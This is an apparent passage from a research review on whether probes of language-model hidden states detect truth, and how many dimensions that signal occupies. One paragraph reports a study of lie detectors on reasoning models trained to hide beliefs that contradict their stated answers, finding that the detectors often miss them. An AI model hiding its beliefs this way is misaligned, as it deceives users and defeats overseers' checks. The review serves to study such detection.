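Misconceptions help distinguish the signal in hidden states from output scores because people often write them even though they're false. For example, many texts repeat the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. A model that has learned to predict such texts may give the claim a high probability, repeat it in every sample and answer "Yes" when asked whether it's correct. All three output scores then indicate confidence in a false answer. On a science quiz, few people would give the wrong answer, so the most probable answer is usually true and the hidden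 states add little information.

The TruthfulQA result therefore counts against the idea that probes detect only probability or popularity. But the comparison with P(True) favours the probe, because the probe was trained on TruthfulQA's own labels and P(True) used none. The probe could have learned what the dataset's correct answers have in common, such as denying a popular claim. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the wording of the answers, using the same labels. The CCS results partly address this objection, since CCS reached 0.85 and 0.80 on the two larger models without labels. But Farquhar and colleagues' work shows that CCS could also have found a difference in style.

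### Length and wording

Answer length explains very little of how well these probes work. Cho and colleagues' length-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered the probe's performance by 1.3%. When Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) ran the same check in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, length alone scored 0.51 to 0.61 on their three datasets, while their probe averaged 0.95.

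Style is harder to rule out. To control for paraphrasing, Cho and colleagues made five versions of each TruthfulQA answer and ran them through Qwen2-7B. In the part of the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones, variance between answers was 17 times the variance between versions of one answer. A probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on altered answers to new questions. However, the alterations only added stock openings such as "Simply put" and "To be precise". The answer that followed was unchanged, and the researchers took the hidden state from its last token. The control shows that an added opening makes little difference, but it doesn't test whether the probe depends on how the answer itself is written.

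Some of Cho and colleagues' other results suggest that style does matter on certain datasets. On HaluEval, a collection of real and invented answers, a probe on GPT-2 scored 0.98, the same as a probe on Qwen2-7B, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters. On SciQ, GPT-2 scored only 0.58 and Qwen2-7B 0.95. GPT-2 is unlikely to match the larger model's knowledge on one dataset and fall so far behind on the other. HaluEval's invented answers probably differ from its real ones in some way that takes little knowledge to detect, although a model could also compare the answers with passages included in the dataset. GPT-2's score of 0.80 on TruthfulQA may have a similar explanation.

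### Answers the model writes itself

In most of these tests, the model processes answers that someone else supplied. Cho and colleagues checked how much this matters on CommonsenseQA, where the model answers with a letter, which is easy to mark. Their detector scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers but only 0.688 on 199 answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself. They also collected 300 free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, but have no comparable figure for them because two automatic judges, one matching keywords and one using Qwen2-7B, agreed too rarely to provide reliable labels.

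Several differences could cause such a drop. A probe can identify a supplied wrong answer just by detecting that the model assigns it a low probability. This signal is much weaker for the model's own answers, because the model mostly gave them a high probability whether they were right or wrong. Paired examples also compare right and wrong answers to the same question, while a model's own right and wrong answers usually come from different questions, which vary in topic and difficulty.

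Models can also recognise answers they don't produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that for an average of 7.2% of questions, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A test that supplies the answers would count this as knowledge. That is reasonable for studying what the hidden states encode, but it does little to predict which mistakes the model will make.

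Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired examples for this reason. They wanted to study the signal without the changes that generated text brings, so their average of 0.95 doesn't estimate how well a probe would catch a chatbot's errors. The 0.688 isn't a firm estimate either, because Cho and colleagues fitted that detector to supplied answers, and one fitted to the model's own answers might do better.

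### Recall of an association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used models' own answers in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly answer Chicago because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. If the sentence is about an obscure person, the model may guess because it has no association to draw on.

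Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then used AUROC again to measure how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers.

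| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

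Page views, which require no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. Much of a probe's success on those errors could therefore come from how familiar the subject is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than chance.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. "Mainly" seems right, since the probe on hidden states still scored up to 0.69 where the simpler signals failed. Some of the contrast between associated and unassociated errors also comes from the method, which labels errors by the effect of attention and then probes hidden states that attention helps to produce. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of blocking attention is expected, but they point out that when they corrupted the hidden states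 directly, associated errors still resembled correct answers more than unassociated errors did.

On questions about the most popular subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors, which probes handle badly, therefore made up roughly three in ten of its errors about these subjects. They were also harder to address with fine-tuning. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they did the same with associated errors, it refused only 33%.

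These low scores fit poorly with the high scores on TruthfulQA, because misconceptions should involve strong associations too. The difference may arise because Cho and colleagues took hidden states at the end of supplied answers, while Cheang and colleagues apparently took them just before the model wrote its own.

### Text unlike the training data

If a model represents the truth of a statement, the representation should survive a typing error. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with ten models from four families. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the result was by its perplexity,

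$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(u_i\mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each of the $N$ tokens after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely followed how often the statements' word sequences appeared in that text.

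Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so low scores can't be due to training on cleaner text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes began at an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of harder exam questions, and at least as steep on the questions the model answered correctly in a standard test. Across models, probe scores hardly declined for Gemma-3 4B and declined most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model.

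Negation didn't lower the scores of the nonlinear probes. This supports the view that earlier probes failed on negated sentences because of their training data. Translation did lower the scores sharply, but without measurably raising perplexity, so how unusual the text is, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the drop.

Haller and colleagues infer that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. Some alterations may also prevent the model from identifying what the sentence is about. For example, a few typos in "Dortmund" may make it hard for the model to retrieve anything about the city. The experiment shows that the signal is fragile, but it doesn't show that the original probes were detecting familiarity instead of truth, because the alterations apply to true and false statements alike.

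### Added premises

Schouten and colleagues studied how probes respond when other sentences come before the one being tested. In one example, the model gets a question about when New York has its shortest days, a premise stating that December falls in New York's winter, and a proposed answer. The estimated probability that the answer is correct should change if the premise is relevant and stay the same if it isn't.

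A logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, responded to relevant premises as expected. Its average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But replacing the premise with random characters changed the probe's output 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. These figures ignore the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may have raised the output in some cases and lowered it in others. Training the probe with premises reduced the two figures to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still a large effect for text that has no bearing on the answer.

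The meaning of "true" in such a test is also unclear. Some of the statements, such as "The children are wet," described a picture the model had no access to. The model had no fact about the world to recall, so a probe could only detect whether the statement followed from the premise. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B depended more than those of the base version on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true even when they conflict with its own assessment.

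### Neither true nor false

A probe that classifies statements only as true or false has no natural way to represent ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) demonstrate this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Given a model's knowledge $K$, they count a statement $\phi$ as true if $P(\phi\mid K)$ is above a threshold, false if $P(\neg\phi\mid K)$ is above a threshold, and neither if both fall short.

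They tested probes on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. To let true-or-false probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a set of plausible labels for each new statement. If the set contained both labels or no label, they counted the result as "neither". The probes still often confidently labeled invented statements as true or false.

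Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame three common assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that human labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token contains the whole signal. The second assumption can fail even on simple facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no information either way. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly.

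Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has three classes and uses every token in the statement. It performed better on both its training topic and new ones. But its third class, "neither", may partly detect strange names, because every training example of that class contained them. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features that respond to unfamiliar names. Real but obscure towns would make a better test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented examples need further validation.

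### When to call it a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann objected to existing probes on both experimental and conceptual grounds. They argue that requiring probabilities to add up to 1 can't distinguish truth from properties that go with it, such as being commonly believed.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, a question that only evidence about the models can settle. Some sceptics, including Murray Shanahan, argue that a basic language model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this argument infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps. Representing truth might likewise help a model predict text.

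With people, economists can pay for honest reports. Suppose someone reports a probability $x$ and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it's false. If their real degree of belief is $p$, they expect to receive

$$1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $x=p$, so honesty pays best. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal beliefs, a judgment that fits today's agents less well. They therefore proposed looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

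The evidence here mostly concerns two of their four standards, accuracy and coherence. Probes are highly accurate on simple statements in ordinary wording but much less accurate on errors that come from strong associations. Coherence is doubtful if random characters can change a probe's output as much as a relevant premise does. Evidence on the other two standards comes from transfer between subjects, for uniformity, and from interventions, for use.

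Other researchers have responded by changing what they mean by belief. Schouten and colleagues accept that they can't separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones, but think their results are useful whoever holds the beliefs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write about "internal probabilistic knowledge" and reject the assumption that $P(\phi)$ and $P(\neg\phi)$ must add up to 1. This is a disagreement about what to measure. Degrees of belief in a statement and its negation, in the usual sense, must add up to 1, so someone with no information might assign 0.5 to each, while evidential support can be low for both.

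*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model when the model answers related questions consistently, without examining its hidden states. Larger models are consistent more often. This approach allows for beliefs that are false, whereas a probe trained on facts is marked wrong when it correctly detects a false belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and check this with five sampled answers. But they discard questions the assistant gets wrong, so their test includes no cases where the model's belief differs from the truth.

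In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors more directly, on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

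## How many dimensions does the signal occupy?

Researchers can ask how many dimensions the signal occupies even when it is unclear whether a probe detects truth or something correlated with it. Published answers range from one to more than a hundred, partly because papers use "dimension" in four senses.

The hidden states may occupy only a few of the thousands of dimensions available. A classifier may need some number of directions to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the model's own output may depend on a different number. The signal may also involve few or many of the hidden state's individual entries, which some papers call neurons. These four counts can differ widely. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, and each is on average 0.01 higher for true statements than for false ones. The averages then differ along a single direction, but the difference involves every entry,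 and the hidden states could occupy any number of dimensions.

### The cloud and the classifier

Cho and colleagues estimated the dimension of the cloud from the distances between neighbouring points. In a cloud with $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so a higher dimension places more of a point's neighbours near the outer edge. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

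$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\log (T_k/T_j)} .$$

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as expected along a line, give an estimated dimension of 1.27. Neighbours at 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, as expected on a flat surface, give 2.53, twice as much. Both values are too high because four neighbours are too few for a good estimate. The estimated dimension of the hidden states fell from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the layer where a probe worked best. These estimates cover all the variation among hidden states, including topic and wording, and the dimension explained only 18% of the variation in probe scores.

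Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS) to count the directions that help a classifier. This method finds the direction that varies most closely with the labels, subtracts what that direction explains, and repeats. They fitted a probe to the first $k$ directions and varied $k$. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA for five of their 11 models.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 5 | 8 | 32 | Best number |
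|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

All 11 models peaked at 2 to 8 directions and then declined. One direction alone came within 0.02 to 0.07 of the peak.

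Adding directions can make a probe worse even when they carry some of the signal. The probe has to estimate a weight for each direction from a limited number of examples, and the resulting error can outweigh a weak signal. Cho and colleagues assume that adding informative directions would do no harm, so their conclusion that the decline shows the extra directions are uninformative is too strong. Lee and colleagues found that the best number of directions depends on how many labelled examples there are. With 200 or fewer, a probe on three PLS directions beat a regularised probe on the whole hidden state, but with 500 or more the full probe did better.

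The best number of directions also depends on the dataset. In a separate test of Qwen2-7B at one fixed layer, scores peaked at 12 directions for TruthfulQA, 5 for FEVER, 3 for SciQ and 2 for CommonsenseQA. But going from 8 directions to 12 on TruthfulQA raised the score only from 0.924 to 0.929, and going from 1 to 3 on SciQ raised it only from 0.963 to 0.967.

### A single shift in correlated noise

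Lee and colleagues separated the mean shift, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, from the rest of the signal. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples: TruthfulQA, dialogues from HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of dialogues that should stay faithful to a source. The table gives average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

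| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four more directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression with regularisation | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |

They conclude that a single mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal. It does supply about three-quarters of the full probe's score above chance. But used alone, it misorders pairs of right and wrong answers 16.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the full probe, so the rest of the hidden state prevents most of those errors.

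The improvement doesn't require a second difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Right answers average 1 higher than wrong ones on $h_1$, and the classes have the same average on $h_2$, so the mean shift is $(1, 0)$. Within each class both numbers are bell-shaped with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If $D$ is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations, then

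$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scoring answers by $h_1$ alone gives $D = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.76.

The best linear score is $h_1 - 0.8h_2$. The gap between the class averages is still 1, but the variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$, so the standard deviation is 0.6, $D$ is 1.67, and the AUROC is 0.88. Although $h_2$ alone has an AUROC of 0.5, it helps because it measures much of the noise in $h_1$, which the classifier can then subtract. For example, if both numbers were higher for long answers, $h_2$ would let the classifier correct for length.

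If we varied the number of PLS directions on these data, performance would peak at two, even though the class averages differ along only one. The first PLS direction is the mean shift, as Lee and colleagues note for any two-class label, and the second corrects for noise. The peaks at 2 to 8 directions that Cho and colleagues found could therefore come from one mean shift and a few directions that cancel noise. Their finding that a classifier based on class averages had an AUROC 0.057 higher on average with PLS than in the full space fits this explanation.

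Lee and colleagues tested how much of the gap between the mean shift and the regularised linear probe comes from correlated noise. Correcting for this noise requires estimating the covariance between every pair of entries, which for 4,096 entries means about 8.4 million numbers. Their datasets had only 4,135 to 20,000 examples, so they used shrinkage, which makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. The resulting linear classifier scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap. The source of the remaining 0.032 is uncertain, but it probably isn't a curved boundary, since a small neural network scored within 0.002 of the regularised linear probe in all nine cases.

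These figures hold only for supplied answers. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe reached 0.943 on paired examples from TruthfulQA, but the mean shift from those examples scored only 0.477 on answers the model had written. The mean shift for the written answers was nearly perpendicular to the one from the paired examples (cosine −0.095). A study that combined both kinds of answer would probably need more directions than a study of either kind alone.

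### Why erasure can't count dimensions

Removing the mean shift brought Lee and colleagues' probes to 0.499. When Cho and colleagues erased one learned direction in each of five models, detection fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. A fifty-dimensional signal would produce the same results, so they don't show that the signal is one-dimensional.

A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the two classes average scores that differ by $w^\top\delta$, where $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ is the mean shift. Erasing the direction of $\delta$ from every hidden state changes the difference between the class averages to

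$$\delta - \frac{\delta^\top\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta = 0 .$$

The class averages now coincide, so every $w$ gives both classes the same average score. The AUROC will be close to 0.5 unless the two classes' scores differ in some other way, such as the shape of their distributions. If truth shifted fifty features, $\delta$ would still be one vector, and removing it would make the averages coincide in all fifty. In the two-number example, erasing $h_1$ leaves only $h_2$, which has an AUROC of 0.5, although $h_2$ had helped raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

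Cho and colleagues make the same point about their own result. Erasing the direction shows that it is necessary for linear detection, but doesn't limit how many dimensions the signal could occupy.

Removing one probe direction after another can make the count too high, because a fitted probe usually doesn't point along the mean shift. Removing its direction then leaves part of the shift behind. In the example, the best probe points along $(1, -0.8)$. After that direction is removed, the averages still differ along the remaining direction, $(0.8, 1)$, and a new probe scores 0.63. With thousands of correlated entries, part of a single mean shift could survive many rounds. Cho and colleagues found that new probes still scored 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model, after 32 rounds of removal, but this doesn't necessarily mean there are more than 32 truth directions.

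### Individual entries and features

To see how many neurons (entries of the hidden state) a probe needs, Lee and colleagues selected the most useful ones and fitted a new probe to those alone. The AUROC was 0.933 with 200 entries, about 5% of the total, and 0.896 with 50. A random set of 100 scored 0.840, about the same as the mean shift alone. When they repeated the selection on five overlapping parts of the data, only four of the top 20 entries appeared every time. So the signal is spread widely enough that many different sets of entries work, which is compatible with its lying along one direction.

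Far fewer neurons may affect the output. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gao and colleagues that intervening on fewer than 0.1% of neurons changes how often a model hallucinates. They point out that the two results are compatible, because many other neurons may reflect the state of the small group that affects the output. A probe can use all of these neurons, whether or not they influence the answer.

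Sparse autoencoder features are another possible unit. Cho and colleagues examined 24,576 of them at layer 6, in the middle of GPT-2. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35%. They chose layer 6 because it was the deepest layer with a ready-made autoencoder. Probes on GPT-2 worked best near the final layer, and individual features might explain more there.

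### Swapping directions between answers

To find how many directions carry a causal effect, Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search. The method takes the hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$ of a correct and an incorrect answer and replaces part of one with the corresponding part of the other:

$$h_a' = h_a + RR^\top(h_b - h_a).$$

The $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If $k = 1$ and the two hidden states lie at 2 and −1 along that direction, the swap moves the first state to −1 and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. Training adjusts $R$ so that these swaps reverse the prediction as often as possible. If three directions contain everything the prediction depends on, a search with $k = 3$ should succeed and one with $k = 1$ should do worse.

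| Model | AUROC with 1 direction | Best AUROC | Best number | AUROC with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 5 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 3 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 3 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 3 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. However, one direction did almost as well as the best number of directions in every model. The effect is nearly the same across the numbers tested, so the exact number at which it peaks means little.

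Cho and colleagues tested the causal effect of a swap on a classifier's prediction, not on the model's answer. The usual form of the method puts the altered hidden state back into the running model and checks whether the model's answer changes, but they ran it on saved hidden states without loading the model. If the classifier is linear, swapping the one direction given by its weights is always enough to reverse its prediction. The experiment therefore limits how many directions a classifier needs, but it doesn't show how many the model uses.

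### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, did intervene in running models, and they found several perpendicular directions that change the answer. They gave five Qwen and Gemma chat models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for "Yes" or "No". They then searched for a cone, which is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

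of $k$ perpendicular directions, excluding zero. Every direction in a truth cone should affect the answer in the same way.

The search minimises a loss with three parts. One rewards directions that produce "Yes" when added to the hidden states of a false statement. Another rewards directions that produce "No" when removed from those of a true statement. The third penalises changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from each finished cone and measured how often removing one made a truthful answer untruthful. The table gives these rates in per cent.

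| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Five-dimensional cones worked almost as well as a single direction in the three larger models, but in the two smaller ones, cones with more than one or two dimensions worked less well. Yu and colleagues infer that a single truth direction captures only part of the structure.

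Changing the answer by adding any of five directions wouldn't be enough to show that several directions matter. Suppose the model's answer depends only on a direction $u$, and five mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.45 with $u$. Adding enough of any of them moves the hidden state along $u$ and can change the answer. But removing one of the five from a state that lies along $u$ would reduce its component along $u$ by only about a fifth. The high rates for removal are therefore better evidence.

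The evidence that these directions represent truth is weaker. Adding a direction should make the model answer "Yes" and removing it should make the model answer "No", so a direction that represents agreement would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues restricted the output to those two words and computed the penalty for side effects on general instructions, which seldom call for a yes-or-no answer. When they lifted the restriction, models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions probably aren't tied to particular English words, but they could still represent agreement. Negated statements wouldn't distinguish truth from agreement, because the correct response to a true negated statement is also "Yes". A better test would ask the model whether each statement is false, so that "Yes" is the correct answer for false statements.

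Yu and colleagues also compared the cone's basis directions in Gemma-2-9B with the difference of means. One direction had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of around a billionth. Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the other directions capture additional structure. But the search procedure probably forced those directions to be perpendicular to the difference of means, because cosines near a billionth are far too small to arise by chance. Lee and colleagues calculate that two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.013.

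### A signal that keeps growing

The strongest case for a signal with many dimensions comes from a calibration method called CORAL. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained probes on multiple-choice questions, but not to predict which option is right. If the model gives option $j$ a probability $p_j$, the target is

$$r_j = \begin{cases}1-p_j & \text{if option } j \text{ is right}\\ -p_j & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

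If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the second is right, the probe's targets are −0.5, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.1. So the probe has to predict the error in the output probabilities, and information that those probabilities already express correctly doesn't help.

Miao and colleagues used principal component analysis to order the directions of the hidden states by how much the states vary along them, then trained probes on the first 1 to 100 directions. Predictive power was still rising at 100 directions, so they conclude that the signal is spread across many dimensions. Even the best probes explained only 6 to 7% of the variance in the target.

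Some of the disagreement with Cho and colleagues comes from the choice of target. A large mean shift between right and wrong options could affect the output probabilities but largely disappear from $r_j$. The remainder might be many weak corrections for particular kinds of question.

The method would also produce a rising curve from a signal with few dimensions. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so the directions with the most variation may have little to do with correctness. If a one-dimensional signal were spread evenly over 100 principal components, each new component would reveal another 1% of it. This effect was large in Lee and colleagues' results, where the mean shift accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. A probe scored 0.795 with the first five directions ordered by variance, 0.926 with five PLS directions, and 0.929 with the first 100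 directions ordered by variance.

Miao and colleagues also trained separate probes on the outputs of all 960 attention heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The best probe explained 8.5% of the variance, and it took 526 heads to reach 80% of the summed scores. This suggests that no small group of heads holds the signal, although hundreds of heads with copies of the same signal would give the same result, because adding the scores treats each head's information as new. When they removed 300 sparse autoencoder features one at a time, the calibration error changed by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Like the counts of entries, these results show that the signal is spread over many components, but not how many dimensions it occupies.

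CORAL uses the probe's predictions to correct the model's probabilities. It subtracts the average predicted error across options from each option's predicted error, adds the result to the model's probability for that option, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it changes only the probabilities, not the hidden states. They trained the probe on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading comprehension and tested it, without further training, on four other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the correction.

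| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 61.9 → 73.5 | 64.3 → 74.4 | 54.2 → 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 81.2 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 81.4 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 |

Accuracy rose by 14% on average relative to its starting level, and calibration error fell by 49%. The gains were large on the two science benchmarks, which most resemble the training questions, and small on mathematics. Miao and colleagues take the transfer as evidence of a general-purpose correctness subspace. But part of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the probabilities the model assigns to certain kinds of answer text, since such a bias could recur across benchmarks. The results don't directly show how many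 dimensions the signal occupies, because the correction used the full hidden state.

### Known facts and mixed facts

Vicidomini studied pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" in small models, and proposed that a model might represent familiar facts with fewer dimensions than unfamiliar ones. The method takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and finds the main direction of those differences. Comparing this direction with a probe on the full hidden state shows how much information the single direction misses. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

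| Statements | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA combined | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts correctly, but the gap for those statements was just 0.011 wider than for the common facts. With only 45 pairs in one set, that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. Combining two kinds of material had a much larger effect. If each kind has its own truth direction, a single axis can only approximate both, while a full probe can use both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that some truth directions are general and others are specific to one domain.

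Vicidomini also reports that, within each model family, the gap narrows as the models' knowledge increases. The measurements on CounterFact only partly support this. Each entry below gives the gap, then the share of facts the model could complete.

| Family | From the least knowledgeable model to the most |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.057 (28%), 0.062 and 0.058 (32%), 0.051 (38%), 0.039 (40%) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.141 (36%), 0.118 (42%) |
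| Gemma 2 | 0.007 (34%), 0.098 (36%) |
| Granite | 0.144 (26%), 0.150 (34%) |

The Llama models follow the pattern and the Qwen models mostly do, but the Gemma and Granite models show the opposite. Such a gap also doesn't measure the number of dimensions. In the two-number example, the mean shift scored 0.12 below the best linear probe even though the class averages differed along only one direction. The gap also depends on which token is used. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and took the hidden state at the answer word, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the difference between the two words then dominated the measurement.

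The number of dimensions depends partly on which kinds of statement researchers include, and the evidence for an extra dimension is stronger when the data include negation. On affirmative statements alone, adding a second direction did not help in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.931, against 0.938 for the single axis). An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.079 on negated ones, while a general direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the main direction of the differences almost matched the polarity-dependent direction in Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional account, with a cosine of 0.959.

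### Which disagreements remain

The difference between Lee and colleagues' single mean shift and Cho and colleagues' 2 to 8 directions comes mainly from method, because a PLS sweep also counts directions that only help to cancel noise. CORAL differs from both in target and method. A PLS sweep on CORAL's target would show how much of the difference comes from each, but Miao and colleagues ordered the directions only by variance.

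It is still unclear how many directions the model itself uses. Cho and colleagues' limit of five applies to a classifier, and Yu and colleagues' five-dimensional cones may represent agreement as well as truth. Running the alignment search inside the model would give a more direct count, particularly if researchers used some prompts to ask whether a statement was true and others to ask whether it was false. They could then find the smallest number of directions they must swap to change the model's judgment under both kinds of prompt. It is also unclear whether that number depends on how well the model has learned a fact, since Vicidomini measured only what a classifier could detect.

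## Does the model use these directions when it answers?

Counting the directions in a signal doesn't show whether the model uses any of them. A probe can read information that no later layer uses, because researchers train the probe separately from the model.

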